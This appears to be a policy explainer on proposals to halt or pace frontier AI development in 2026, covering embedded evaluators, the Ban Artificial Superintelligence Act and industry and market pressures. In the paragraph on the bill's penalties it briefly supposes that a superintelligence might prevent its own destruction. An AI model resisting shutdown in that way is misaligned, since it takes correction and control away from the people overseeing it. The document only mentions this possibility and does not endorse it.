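Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley, criticized the November essay in which Meta's Alexandr Wang asked the industry to take "meaningfully different actions". Fithian noted that Wang never said Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, Fithian calls for an immediate stop to training new frontier models and for negotiations with China to make the stop international. He suspects that company leaders avoid this option because it would take power out of their hands.

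Pacing falls well short of what halt advocates demand. The Future of Life Institute wants superintelligence prohibited until scientists agree that it is safe, but pacing would not prohibit it. PauseAI would have stopped general models at about GPT-4's level, whereas under Amodei's proposal companies would continue far beyond it.

But one part of his plan, the embedded evaluators, could help a halt. Scher of MIRI would put resident auditors inside AI companies to check that banned research has stopped, and these auditors would do much the same job. If evaluators learn how to find hidden training runs or undeclared research, treaty inspectors could use the same methods. The evaluators' access may be disappointing, though. Mowshowitz reports that companies have let evaluators in without giving them everything employees can see, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

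Halt advocates also gained a larger audience. Nate Soares of MIRI appeared on Tucker Carlson's show and Daniel Kokotajlo on Joe Rogan's. The writer Jasmine Sun said on the ChinaTalk podcast that public anger about data centres had merged with concern about uncontrolled agents. This gives halt advocates more allies, but people who oppose a local data centre don't necessarily want a treaty with China.

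### Can companies slow themselves?

Several analysts who don't advocate a halt doubt that the companies can carry out even the slowdown they propose. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

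The stock market adds to the pressure. In September, both companies were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, though Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's offering. AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's essay. Spending on AI equipment and buildings may reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a serious slowdown would affect the whole economy.

Martin also explains why the companies prefer to pace development rather than pause it. Many people in the industry believe that someone will eventually invent any technology that is possible, which would make an indefinite pause impractical. They hope to delay superintelligence until the safeguards are ready. Halt advocates can accept much of this, because most of them want to prevent superintelligence until it is safe, which needn't mean forever. The two sides disagree about how long governments could delay it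 if they tried.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the technology scholar Dave Karpf questions whether the evaluators would be independent. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the law requires it, and that banks face heavy fines. Evaluators at Anthropic would work beside engineers whose pay, he says, starts at around $400,000. If the evaluators earned far less, many would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earned as much, the money would come from people who had invested in the company. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

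Karpf's argument is a good reason to make evaluators independent by law, but he goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already asked governments to require evaluators at other companies. In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He also opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter laws. He therefore favors stronger regulation than the accord his company signed.

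### How far has the demand reached Congress?

The main bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules and can review new models. Sanders rejected pacing when he introduced the bill. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, he said that someone heading for a cliff should "hit the brakes", not merely accelerate less.

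The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than most halt advocates do. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, which would also cover AGI. Their press release instead describes a system that exceeds human abilities in most domains. The difference matters because a company might build a system that matches people years before it built one that surpassed them.

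The government could force a company that broke the ban to close, a punishment the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". An individual could go to prison for up to 20 years, roughly the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, though a true superintelligence might be able to prevent this.

The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to stop others from building it. But the American ban wouldn't depend on China's agreement. If the bill passed before a treaty, the United States would halt alone, which most halt advocates don't want. That could still help American negotiators, who could show Beijing that their own companies had already stopped. The bill also resembles a slowdown in that companies could resume advanced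 development once the department had approved their models.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the present path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on much milder rules. The day before, Trump had told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. By superintelligence he meant AI in general, but a president who opposes stifling it would probably veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each house.

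The sponsors wanted Democrats to make the bill a priority if they won control of Congress in the November midterm elections. Later that month, Sanders called on "the new Democratic majority" to pause advanced AI, ban superintelligence and stop the building of new data centres. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, made a similar call the same day and said it must be Congress's "top priority". The demand has supporters in both houses, but their statements don't change what companies may do.

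In September, ten House members from both parties backed a more modest effort, asking House leaders to speed up AI oversight bills already before Congress, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Oversight could slow some releases, but it falls far short of a prohibition.

The federal measures already in force are even weaker. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which companies may choose to share new models with the government before release. Earlier that year, his administration cited national security to block new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies complied voluntarily until it reversed the orders. This is the closest the federal government has come to stopping an AI company, but the orders blocked only the release of models the companies had already trained.
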